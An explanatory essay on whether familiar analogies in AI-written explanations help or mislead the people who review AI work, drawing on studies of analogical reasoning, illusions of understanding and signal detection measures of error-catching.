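# Whether familiar analogies in AI explanations help or mislead human overseers

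## What is being asked, and how it can be measured

An analogy explains one thing by saying that its parts are related in the same way as the parts of another. AI systems use analogies to explain technical work to people, some of whom must decide whether to accept it. In a hypothetical case, an AI system proposes a change to a clinic's website, where the page of free appointments loads slowly because the site fetches the list from a distant database every time someone opens it. The change keeps a copy of the list on the website's own server. The clinic's manager, who must approve the change but does not program, reads that this is like keeping milk in the fridge instead of driving to the shop for every cup of tea.

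The familiar thing an analogy starts from is its source: here, milk, a fridge and a shop. The unfamiliar thing it explains is its target: here, the stored copy. The mapping is the list of which part of the source stands for which part of the target. The shop stands for the distant database, the fridge for the website's own server, the milk for the list of appointments and the drive for the slow fetch. With the mapping in hand, the manager can carry over other things she knows about milk, and each claim about the target that she reaches this way is a candidate inference. (The vocabulary comes from structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of how people match two situations part by part.)

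Candidate inferences can be true or false. Stored copies go out of date, just as milk goes off, and a manager who thinks of this might ask what replaces the copy after a patient books a slot. But sour milk smells, while an out-of-date list looks exactly like a fresh one. A manager who carries the smell over will expect somebody to notice when the list is out of date. Suppose the AI's change lacks the step that refreshes the copy, so that two patients can book the same slot. Thinking about milk might help the manager find this error, or it might leave her comfortable with a change she should have sent back. Experiments on people are needed to find out which, because nobody can tell by inspecting the analogy.

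An overseer is someone who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject what an AI system produced. In software, overseers now have a great deal of AI work to review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 82% said that developers review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if reviewers seem overstretched, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

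When a reviewer knows what a change is for but not how each part works, the most readily available source for the rest is the AI's own account. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says that colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he himself barely looks at raw code. Overseers also ask for explanations. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards, the experts said they needed, among other things, insight into how the AI reaches its decisions.

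Researchers call methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than they do "scalable oversight". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the aim as reliable supervision of systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's own. Bodkin and colleagues add that AI systems may produce more than people can review long before the content becomes too hard for experts to understand. An analogy seems to help with both problems because it is quick to read and requires no expertise. Requiring no expertise also makes it risky. The clinic's manager can check all of the analogy's claims about milk but none of those about databases, and her confidence in the first may carry over to the second.

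### Liking, feeling, knowing and catching errors

People who call an explanation good may mean that they liked it, that they felt they understood it, that they could pass a test on the subject, or that they could now spot a mistake in it. Experiments have shown that an explanation can produce some of these outcomes without the others.

Whether people like an explanation is the easiest measure to observe and the least informative. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) discusses a German YouTube video that introduces force by saying, among other things, that a car has a lot of it. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer argue that such examples suggest a body can store force, a well-known error among physics learners. By June 2021 the video had nearly 600,000 views, with 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

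They then ran an experiment that separates the feeling of understanding from understanding as tested. They made two videos of a little over two minutes each, with the same visuals, the same speaker and the same golf ball. One taught correctly that a force changes an object's motion. The other taught that a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out, which fits what anyone sees when a cyclist stops pedalling. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer assigned 149 trainee primary teachers at random to one video or the other. On a scale where 1 is the strongest belief of having understood and 5 the weakest, viewers of the wrong video averaged 1.66 and viewers of the correct one 1.71, no real difference. Their test results differed a great deal:

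| | Wrong video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correct ideas, before | 48% | 45% |
| Score for correct ideas, after | 50% | 63% |
| Score for the misconception, before | 34% | 33% |
| Score for the misconception, after | 65% | 35% |

Viewers found the misconception as convincing as the truth, although Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected them to find it more convincing. This is still a problem, because a viewer's sense of having understood doesn't indicate which video they saw. Two features of the study limit how well it applies to overseers. The belief scale mixes liking with understanding (one item praises the choice of examples, another says "I understand what force means in physics"), so it can't show how the two differ. The trainees also knew little physics and had no particular reason to doubt the video, whereas someone checking an AI's work knows that it may be wrong.

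In a much older experiment, reported in *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 students that the texts they were given could contain contradictions and asked them to find them. Each student also rated, from 1 to 4, how well they had understood each text. The contradictions were blunt and always between the last two sentences. In a passage on politics and the media, one sentence described unexplained swings in voters' opinions and the next explained why those opinions were so stable. They counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction but still rated their understanding 3 or 4.

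How often this happened depended on the setting. When the text was a single paragraph and the wording presented the contradictory claim as already established, 3 of 47 students had the illusion. When two introductory paragraphs came first and the wording presented the claim as a new conclusion, 24 of 47 did. Glenberg and colleagues reason that readers compare a claim with earlier text when its wording marks it as old information, but simply add it on when the wording marks it as new. An analogy before a technical claim is a kind of introduction, but the experiment did not test analogies, and an engineer responsible for a product may read more carefully than a student earning course credit. The students' task was easier in another respect, because both halves of each contradiction were on the page, while an AI's error may conflict only with code or facts that are missing from its explanation.

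The most important outcome for an overseer is catching errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they name error detection as one way it can do so. A more demanding way is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and keeping to one's own judgement when it is wrong. Studies of AI advice have their own measures of appropriate reliance. An explanation may leave people pleased, confident and even better informed without improving either error detection or appropriate reliance.

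### The illusion of explanatory depth

One reason people's sense of understanding can differ from what they know is the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe that one can explain how something works until asked to. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, and then read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

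The second ratings were lower. Many later studies use a shorter version (rate, explain, rate again) and find the same drop. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. So the illusion is strongest for the kind of knowledge a technical explanation is supposed to supply.

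*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests why this might be. People confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, and the question "How does this work?" can mean either. An analogy can cause the same confusion. The clinic's manager now knows what the stored copy is for and roughly why it saves time, and she may mistake this for knowing how the site keeps the copy up to date. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns more broadly that people treat what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as something they already know, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access gets easier. This warning concerns AI answers in general, with or without analogies.

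The drop in ratings is an imperfect measure of the illusion. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) added a control group that copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained something. Explaining one thing also lowered ratings for others. For example, people claimed to know less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zipper. Part of the drop therefore comes from answering the same question twice, and another part looks like a general loss of confidence. To test whether an analogy inflates the illusion, an experimenter needs a comparison group that gets the same explanation without the analogy and rates, explains and rates again in the same way.

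Still, the middle step has a practical use. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that use Rozenblit and Keil's request for an explanation. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would have to explain it to independent auditors without help from an AI, and development of that piece would stop if they could not.

### Confidence measured against a test

Researchers need a test score to tell how far a person's self-rating is from their actual understanding, because comparing two self-ratings can't show this. They can compare ratings with scores in two ways, which are easily confused. Overconfidence is how much people's judged understanding exceeds their tested understanding. Relative accuracy is the correlation, within one person, between how well they think they understood each topic and how well they scored on it.

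Overconfidence and relative accuracy can give opposite results for the same reader. Suppose a reader expects to score 80%, 70% and 60% on three topics but scores 60%, 50% and 40%. This reader is overconfident by 20 points on every topic, but relative accuracy is 1 because the reader ranked the topics correctly. A second reader expects 40%, 50% and 60% and scores 60%, 50% and 40%. This reader is not overconfident on average, but relative accuracy is −1 because the expected ranking is the reverse of the actual one.

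Relative accuracy is especially important for an overseer with little time, because it determines what they choose to check again. In the survey that Kerner describes, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. If an analogy raised confidence evenly across all topics, a reviewer could correct for it by being a little less confident about everything. But that correction would not work if the analogy raised confidence most on the topics the reviewer understood worst, because the reviewer would still choose the wrong things to check.

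### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Both measures concern what people think of their own understanding. An overseer's job ends in a decision about the AI's answer, and for decisions the measure to look at is discrimination: how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, apart from how readily they accept answers in general. The usual formula comes from signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty:

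d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept 10% of all answers or 90%. d′ rises as a person accepts more of the right answers and rejects more of the wrong ones.

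In an invented example, an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without an analogy, the overseer accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. When each answer comes with an analogy, these rates rise to 85% and 60%.

| Out of 100 answers | Without analogy | With analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 68 |
| Right answers rejected | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 12 |
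| Wrong answers rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 76 |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Without the analogy, d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, and with it 1.036 − 0.253; both are about 0.78. With the analogy, the overseer is readier to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Total acceptances rise from 64 to 80, and the number of wrong answers accepted rises by half.

Researchers who measured only accuracy would find a gain of eight correct decisions and might recommend the analogies. But the gain arises because the AI is mostly right, so almost anything that makes overseers accept more answers raises accuracy. An overseer who approved everything unread would make 80 correct decisions, more than in either column, and would catch no errors. If only 50 of the 100 answers were right, the same acceptance rates would give 65 correct decisions without the analogies and, on average,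 62.5 with them. The gain would become a loss, although neither the overseer nor the analogies had changed. Measuring only trust, or how often people followed the AI, would be even less informative, because it would show a rise without showing whether the extra trust went to right or wrong answers.

For comparison, an analogy that really helped might raise acceptance of right answers to 85% and leave acceptance of wrong ones at 40%, for a d′ of about 1.29. The overseer would make 80 correct decisions, the same number as one who approves everything, but would catch 12 of the 20 errors.

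Accepting answers more readily is sometimes reasonable. In the example, the analogies save 12 right answers from rejection but let 4 more wrong ones through, so they are worth using unless accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be acceptable when the answers are about a slow web page, but almost certainly not when they are about a drug dose. But an overseer who wants to accept more answers can do so without analogies, and will then know that the standard has dropped.

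If one overseer goes from accepting 8 of 20 errors to accepting 12, the change could easily be chance, so an experiment needs many people or many wrong answers. A study in which every explanation is correct cannot show whether people would have noticed a bad one. Experiments on teaching seldom ask anyone to accept or reject an AI's answer. Their closest equivalent is a test whose wrong options match the false candidate inferences that an analogy makes tempting.

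## Electric current as flowing water or a moving crowd

Structure-mapping theory explains which candidate inferences people draw from an analogy. If it is right, we can predict some of a reader's mistakes about the target from what the reader believes about the source. Electric circuits are a good test of this because the correct answers are known exactly, and people commonly picture a circuit in two ways, as water running through pipes or as a crowd pushing through gates.

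### From a source to candidate inferences

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, sorts what people know about a situation into attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one object: the sun is yellow. A relation connects two or more objects: the planet revolves around the sun. Some relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. Gentner's main example is the comparison of a hydrogen atom to the solar system, which people interpret as follows:

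1. They align the objects. The sun stands for the nucleus and a planet for the electron.
2. They drop the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. They keep relations. The planet revolves around the sun, so the electron revolves around the nucleus.
4. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference that Gentner calls systematicity. The sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only "heavier". Mass forms a system with attraction, distance and orbit, in which a change to one affects the others, and temperature plays no part in that system.
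5. They project candidate inferences. Whatever the connected system contains that they did not yet know about the atom, they now suppose to be true of it.

The order can vary because people sometimes use matching relations to work out which objects correspond. Physicists no longer think electrons travel in orbits, so even this famous analogy leads to a false candidate inference.

None of the five steps checks whether an inference is true. Systematicity favours inferences that are connected to one another, and false inferences can be closely connected. For example, the clinic's manager should drop the smell of sour milk because it is an attribute, but she knows it as part of a causal chain (milk goes off, so it smells, so somebody throws it out), and people prefer to carry over that kind of connected knowledge.

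Gentner recognises that whether people accept an analogy depends on whether its candidate inferences are plausible, which she treats as separate from how people produce those inferences. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, add that people must check each inference against what they already know about the target. The clinic's manager doesn't know databases, so cannot check the inferences this way.

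### Two mappings for one circuit

In a simple circuit, a battery drives current around a loop of wire, and a resistor in the loop hinders it. Voltage is how hard the battery pushes, resistance is how much the resistor hinders the current, and current is how much electricity passes a point each second. Gentner and Gentner matched the parts of the circuit to both flowing water and a moving crowd. Their crowd is a group of mice running on a race course while a loudspeaker broadcasts encouragement.

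| Circuit | Flowing water | Moving crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Water | Mice |
| Wire | Pipe | Wide corridor |
| Battery | Pump or reservoir | Loudspeaker |
| Resistor | Narrow section of pipe | Gate in a barrier |
| Voltage | Water pressure | How hard the mice push forward |
| Resistance | Narrowness of the pipe | Narrowness of the gate |
| Current | Water passing per second | Mice passing per second |

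Flowing water and a moving crowd both have the relations that matter. A stronger push increases the flow, a narrower path reduces it, and as much flows out of any point as flows into it. Together the first two relations give Ohm's law, I = V/R, where I is current, V is voltage and R is resistance. Current and voltage also have separate counterparts in both analogies, which matters because beginners tend to merge the two into a single idea of strength.

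The proportions in the water and crowd analogies do not match those in a circuit. Gentner and Gentner put the pipe at about 100 times the width of its narrow section and the corridor at about 10 times the width of the gate, whereas a resistor typically has a million times the resistance of the wire. Someone who applied either analogy's proportions to a circuit would overestimate how much the wire hinders the current.

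### Four circuits, worked out

Suppose the battery supplies 6 volts and the resistor is 3 ohms, so the current is 6/3 = 2 amperes. We can then add a second identical battery or resistor, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

A 6-volt battery connected to a 3-ohm resistor produces a current of 6/3 = 2 amperes. Two such batteries in series add their voltages, so the current doubles to 12/3 = 4 amperes. Two batteries in parallel still supply 6 volts, so the current stays at 2 amperes, but each battery provides half the current and lasts longer. With one battery, two resistors in series add their resistances, so the current halves to 6/6 = 1 ampere. Two resistors in parallel each have the full 6 volts across them, so each passes 2 amperes and the total doubles to 4.

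| Part added | Current | Prediction from water in reservoirs | Prediction from a crowd at gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | Doubles | Right: stacking the reservoirs doubles the height of the water, and so the pressure | Right: more encouragement, more push |
| Battery in parallel | Unchanged | Right: two reservoirs side by side are no higher than one | Easily wrong: a second loudspeaker seems to add push wherever it stands |
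| Resistor in series | Halves | Right: the water has to get through two narrow sections | Right: the mice have to get through two gates |
| Resistor in parallel | Doubles | Often wrong: two obstacles seem worse than one | Right: two gates side by side let through twice as many mice |

Beginners can get both series circuits right without any analogy, by assuming that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less. The same assumption gives the wrong answer for both parallel circuits, so the choice between the water and crowd analogies should affect their answers there.

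Gentner and Gentner describe one person who pictured electricity as water and wrongly predicted less current through parallel resistors. A second narrow pipe beside the first actually lets more water through, just as a second resistor in parallel lets more current through. The mistake comes from thinking of a narrow pipe only as an obstacle, when it is also an opening. When the experimenter suggested a crowd instead, the same person imagined two gates side by side and quickly concluded that the resistance would be half as great.

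### What people predicted

Gentner and Gentner then ran two experiments. The first had 36 high-school and college students who knew little physical science. Each student compared the four larger circuits with the simple one, marking whether the current and voltage in each would be greater, equal or less. The students reported only afterwards, for each circuit, whether they had thought of a flowing fluid, moving objects or something else.

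The analysis covered the 15 students who had consistently pictured current as either a fluid (seven students) or moving objects (eight). All seven in the fluid group had also answered two questions about reservoirs correctly. The fluid group was more accurate on batteries than on resistors, while the moving-objects group was more accurate on resistors, especially parallel ones. Gentner and Gentner report this crossover as statistically significant (F(1,13) = 4.53, p < .05), but that F value corresponds to a p of about .053, just above the usual .05 threshold.

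The crossover is still good evidence of a kind, because it can't come from one group being better at physics. But the students chose their own pictures and named them after answering, so some may have named the picture that best fitted their answers.

In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught the analogies. They gave 18 students with little or no knowledge of electronics a brief introduction to Ohm's law and one of three analogies: a crowd of mice (seven students), water driven by a pump (six) or water from a reservoir (five). All the students included had solved at least four of five simple calculations with I = V/R. The students then compared current and voltage at several points in the four larger circuits with the simple circuit, and later marked their estimates on scales. They also answered questions about the mice or water alone, for example how fast water would flow from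 two reservoirs side by side.

Gentner and Gentner expected the crowd group to do best on parallel resistors and the reservoir group to do best on parallel batteries.

| Share of answers | Crowd | Pump | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current equal or greater (comparison) | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current greater (scale) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| Parallel resistors: voltage unchanged (comparison) | 86% | 42% | 50% |
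| Parallel batteries: voltage unchanged (comparison) | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage unchanged (scale) | 86% | 33% | 20% |
| Correct answers about flow in the source itself | 32% | 42% | 35% |

The results supported the prediction about resistors, but less strongly than the 93% suggests, because that figure includes credit for the wrong answer that the current stays equal. When only the right answer counted, the crowd group still led, but the differences were not significant.

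Contrary to the prediction about batteries, the reservoir group did no better than the others at seeing that a second battery in parallel leaves the voltage unchanged. To find out why, Gentner and Gentner examined the students' answers about water and found that most did not understand reservoirs either. In later interviews, even college-educated people described water as leaving the source strong and fast and weakening as it went along, with a sharp drop at the narrow section. People make the same mistake about electric current. The students may have applied the analogy correctly, but their understanding of water was wrong.

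This explains why the reservoir group did badly, but not why the crowd group did well. The crowd group, at 32% correct, understood its own source no better than the others understood theirs, and Gentner and Gentner had thought the crowd was a poor guide to batteries. Yet on the scales it did significantly better than both water groups on parallel batteries. With groups of five to seven people, chance may account for much of the difference. Gentner and Gentner also suspect that a one-page description was too short to make everyone adopt the analogy they had been taught. The evidence that each source helps where the other misleads therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

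### Different sources, different errors

The analogy a person uses for electricity affects which mistakes they make, and so probably which of an AI's mistakes they miss as an overseer. Suppose an AI wrongly tells two readers that adding a second resistor in parallel will lower the current. A reader who pictures resistors as narrow pipes that obstruct the flow will probably agree, while one who pictures them as gates will object. If the AI wrongly says that adding a second battery in parallel will double the current, the reader who pictures batteries as reservoirs is the one likely to object, provided they know how reservoirs behave.

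If the two errors are equally common, both readers may catch the same number of errors, and an experimenter who compared only those totals would conclude that the choice of source makes no difference. But the choice would matter a great deal if one error were dangerous and the other harmless. An AI system that chooses the source also influences which of its own errors will look plausible, whether or not it was trained to do so.

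The evidence doesn't show that either analogy is better than none, because neither experiment had a group that learned about circuits without one. The participants also made their own predictions, while an overseer judges someone else's answer. An electrical engineer would use I = V/R instead of an analogy, but the participants, like the clinic's manager, were reasoning about a subject they didn't know.

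The students' trouble with reservoirs also weakens the case for using familiar sources, because people can be familiar with a source without understanding it. Nearly everyone has used a tap, but few people have had to work out what happens when two tanks feed the same pipe. Educators have long used the water analogy to introduce electricity, and physics lessons built on analogies have the same problem. Writing out the mapping part by part at least shows which facts about the source the explanation depends on.

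### Finding an analogy and testing one

People are bad at finding analogies themselves, so an AI system that supplies one saves them some work. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used a puzzle about a tumour to show how bad people are at this. A doctor has rays that can destroy the tumour, but rays strong enough to do so also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays have no effect. The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

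In *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), people first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined to explode under a large force but not a small one, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In one experiment, 27 people memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones and then tried the tumour puzzle. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 people found the converging rays, compared with 3 of 15 without that hint. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so most people without the hint had the answer in memory but did not think to use it.

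A follow-up study, *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), tested ways to help people notice the connection without a hint. According to Needham and Begg's (1991) summary, stating the principle behind the story or drawing a diagram of it seldom helped, but reading two such stories did. Pedone and colleagues (2001) report that, across the 1980 and 1983 experiments, about 10% of people found the converging-rays solution without a story, about 30% found it after reading one, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint.

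Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, found a benefit from two stories only when people had to describe how the stories were alike, and the benefit disappeared after half an hour spent on an unrelated questionnaire. The last column of the table below includes people who needed no hint, except in the first row, where a separate group received the hint from the start.

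| Stories read before the puzzle | Solved without a hint | Solved in all, with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| The general and two irrelevant stories (Gick and Holyoak) | 20% | 92% |
| The general alone (Gick and Holyoak) | 43% | 76% |
| Two relevant stories, compared (Catrambone and Holyoak) | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant stories, not compared (Catrambone and Holyoak) | 16% | 74% |
| Two relevant stories, compared, then a 30-minute break (Catrambone and Holyoak) | 11% | 71% |

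Catrambone and Holyoak did get people to notice the connection after a week, but it took three stories, detailed questions about them and a reworded puzzle.

An overseer who reads "this is like keeping milk in the fridge" has both the story and the hint to use it. AI systems are also good at supplying comparisons that people approve of. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had people rate completions of word analogies such as "kitten is to cat as chick is to ...". Completions from five of six language models scored higher on average than completions written by people. The largest advantage was only 0.18 on a 7-point scale, and it disappeared when the comparison covered only the most common answers. The raters judged how alike two word pairs seemed and did not have to draw any conclusions from the analogies.

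Overseers still have to test the analogies they are given, and Gick and Holyoak found signs that people can follow a bad one. In their first experiment, one group of ten read a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The matching idea is to cut a path to the tumour, although the puzzle states that operating is impossible. Eight of the ten proposed some such operation, against 43% of everyone else. They didn't necessarily believe it would work. The instructions asked for every idea that came to mind, four of the eight needed a reminder to use the story, and most people who proposed operating thought it dubious. The story suggested an idea that the puzzle ruled out, and people could doubt it because they knew the rules. The puzzle stated those rules, but an AI's explanation might leave such rules out.

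A good analogy also led people to propose fewer alternatives. In a larger experiment with 143 students, those who read about the attack on the fortress proposed an average of 1.17 solutions besides the converging rays, while those who read no story proposed 2.12. Only 2% of the story group thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of the group without a story. Gick and Holyoak counted solutions, so this is only indirect evidence about how well people find faults. But a reviewer also has to think of possibilities that the explanation leaves out, and one who has just found a satisfying parallel may stop looking sooner.

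### The dispute over purpose and surface similarity

The five steps leave out a person's reason for wanting the analogy, which other researchers thought they should include. Gentner mentions work from the early 1980s by Mark Burstein and Jaime Carbonell, who organised analogies around shared goals. The experiment with 143 students gives their view some support. A third group read a story in which the general sends small groups down the same roads to stage a parade that the whole country can see, rather than to attack. The description of the general's solution was almost identical, but 49% of this group found the converging rays, against 76% of those who read about the attack and 8% of those who read no story. When Gick and Holyoak asked other students how likely each story was to suggest the converging rays, they rated the two similarly, so they did not foresee the difference.

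Gentner replies that people produce inferences first and consider purpose and plausibility afterwards. If they carried over only what already seemed appropriate, they could never learn anything unexpected from an analogy. Structure-mapping theory can also account for the parade result. A goal is connected to the actions that serve it, so a story with a different goal shares a smaller connected system with the puzzle and should help less. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute.

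The reply raises a problem for oversight. The milk analogy most readily conveys the connected system that explains why the website will be faster, but the manager needs to find out whether the change is safe to approve. If purpose enters only at the judging stage, she has to raise the question of safety herself.

The other objection is that superficial features strongly influence which earlier cases people think of, which is odd if analogy depends on relations. Catrambone and Holyoak cite an experiment in which people connected two problems unprompted, even after several days, as long as the problems shared one conspicuous surface feature. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* answers that the kind of similarity that brings a case to mind differs from the kind that supports mapping and inference. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists retrieval by surface features among the generalisations from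 this research, and notes that others later disputed them.

If the answer is right, surface features mislead overseers most when they have to think of a similar case themselves. An AI that supplies an analogy spares them that step, but they face it again when they start checking and have to think of earlier cases in which something similar went wrong. The clinic's manager is likely to remember last year's trouble with the website. She is less likely to remember the printed timetable in the waiting room that kept advertising a cancelled clinic for a month, although it failed in the same way that a stored copy can.

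## Analogies in physics and medical teaching

The circuit experiments left open whether using an analogy is better than using none. Researchers who study physics teaching have made that comparison, with more students and harder ideas. Their results apply only partly to overseers, because a student has to understand a lesson that is nearly always correct, while an overseer has to find out whether an explanation is correct. But students return to a subject over months or years, so their teachers can see which wrong ideas persist after better explanations.

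### A book on a table

When a book lies on a table, gravity pulls it down and the table pushes it up equally hard. Many students don't believe in the upward push, because they think an object at rest can't exert a force. Brown and Clement (1987) interviewed 21 high-school students who had never studied physics, and 14 of them at first denied that the table pushes up on the book.

A teacher could explain that a table pushes up on a book by telling students that the table is a very stiff spring. Anyone who has pressed on a spring has felt it push back, and a table does give very slightly under a book. But a student can agree about the spring and still object that a table is nothing like one because it is rigid. In *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies and explanatory models*, Brown describes a way round this objection, the bridging analogy, which is a case partway between the source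 and the target. The lesson starts with an anchor, a case that students already judge correctly, which here is a hand pressing on a spring. It then moves to the bridge, a book on a flexible table, and ends with the book on a solid table.

A little arithmetic makes the point of the bridge clearer. A spring pushes back with a force F = kx, where x is how far it gives and k is its stiffness. Suppose the book weighs 10 newtons (it has a mass of about a kilogram). Each support gives until its push equals the book's weight. The stiffnesses here are invented:

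| Support | Stiffness | How far it gives | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft spring | 1,000 newtons per metre | 1 cm | 10 newtons |
| Flexible table | 10,000 newtons per metre | 1 mm | 10 newtons |
| Solid table | 10,000,000 newtons per metre | 0.001 mm | 10 newtons |

The push is the same in every row, but its visible effect shrinks until it is too small to see. Students who deny that the table pushes are judging whether there is a push by whether they can see its effect.

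Brown and Clement split the 14 students into two matched groups, who thought aloud as they worked through a written explanation. One group's explanation used a chain of bridging analogies, and the other's used a more standard method of teaching by example. The bridging group did significantly better on the original problem and on new ones, and rated their explanation as significantly more "understandable and believable". Their sense of understanding rose along with their actual understanding, whereas Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's viewers had felt as sure of a wrong account of force as of a right one. But Brown and Clement taught a true conclusion, so the students' ratings can't show whether a chain of bridging analogies would make a false one just as believable.

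Clement (1993), in *Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions*, used bridging analogies in physics lessons on the table's push, friction and collisions. According to the summary in Podolefsky (2008), *Analogical Scaffolding*, the 150 high-school students who had these lessons gained two to three times as much between the first test and the second as the 55 who had standard lessons without analogies, on all three topics. Some of that advantage may have come from other differences, since lessons that researchers design around a known misconception probably spend more time on it than standard lessons do. Schools still use the method, and STEM Learning's *Using bridging analogies to teach about balanced forces* (2024) recommends it for pupils in the first years of secondary school.

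### Why small steps helped

Bridging did not work for every topic. Podolefsky describes teaching interviews in which Brown and Clement tried it on four problems with four students. It changed students' minds about the book on the table and about a puck sliding across a floor, for which the anchor was two brushes with their bristles rubbing together. It failed for one roller skater pushing off another, for which the anchor was two train cars with springs between them. It also failed for one billiard ball hitting another, for which the anchor was a train car with a man standing on its end, which runs into another car carrying a long log.

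Brown and Clement attribute the failures to anchors that shared only an abstract pattern with the problem, while the successful anchors also shared some material features. In structure-mapping theory, matching relations make an analogy good, but a student who doubts the conclusion may also need the two cases to look alike. With four students, this is only a suggestion. If it is right, a resemblance that makes a true analogy easier to accept could do the same for a false one, so overseers have reason to be careful.

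Another explanation, from *Refocusing core intuitions* (1993), is that students change their minds about what can exert a force when their picture of the situation gains a concrete feature that could produce the force. In the flexible table, that feature is bending. A student who then imagines the solid table bending by an invisible amount can attribute the push to that bending.

Small steps also make it easier to find out where someone disagrees. A teacher learns little about a student's objection when the student simply rejects "a table is like a spring", but if the student accepts the comparison for a flexible table and not for a solid one, they can measure whether a solid table bends at all. Experts also use bridges to check their own reasoning. Clement gave expert problem solvers a puzzle about two springs carrying equal weights, one with wider coils than the other. Several compared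 the springs to a long and a short rod, reasoned that the long rod would bend more, and correctly predicted that the wide spring would stretch more. But a coil is not obviously like a straight rod, and Clement saw experts use in-between cases to check whether an analogy of this kind was valid.

An overseer could ask for a bridge for the same reason. The clinic's manager might use a printed copy of the appointment list on the reception desk as an intermediate example between milk in a fridge and a stored copy of the list. The printed copy goes out of date without a smell to reveal it, and its owner has to remember to replace it. The manager would still need to check the last step, from the printed copy to the software, because a chain of plausible steps can end in a mistake and the manager, unlike the physics teacher, doesn't already know that the conclusion is true.

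### Waves on a string, sound and light

A bridge connects one source to one target, but sometimes no single familiar thing has all the right relations. Electromagnetic waves, which include light and radio waves, are like this. Textbooks draw them as a wavy line. The line is a graph of how strong the electric field is at each point along the wave's path, and nothing in space actually has that shape. To read the drawing correctly, students need to know two things about the simplest kind of electromagnetic wave:

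- It travels, so a point where the line crosses zero at one instant will have a strong field a moment later.
- It fills space, so the field is the same at points directly above, below or beside each other, whether or not they touch the drawn line.

A wave on a string is a good source for the first fact but a bad one for the second, because a string moves in a single plane. Sound spreads through a whole room, so it is a good source for the second.

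Podolefsky and his adviser, Noah Finkelstein, used this difference to test what students carry over from an analogy. In two large university physics courses, they randomly assigned classes to a tutorial that started from waves on a string, one that started from sound, or one that covered only electromagnetic waves. The students later ranked the average signals that four antennas would receive from a wave, which are all equal. One wrong answer gave a weaker signal to an antenna away from the drawn line, which makes sense to someone thinking of a string. Another gave a weaker signal to an antenna where the line crosses zero, which makes sense to someone who knows that the wave fills space but forgets that it travels.

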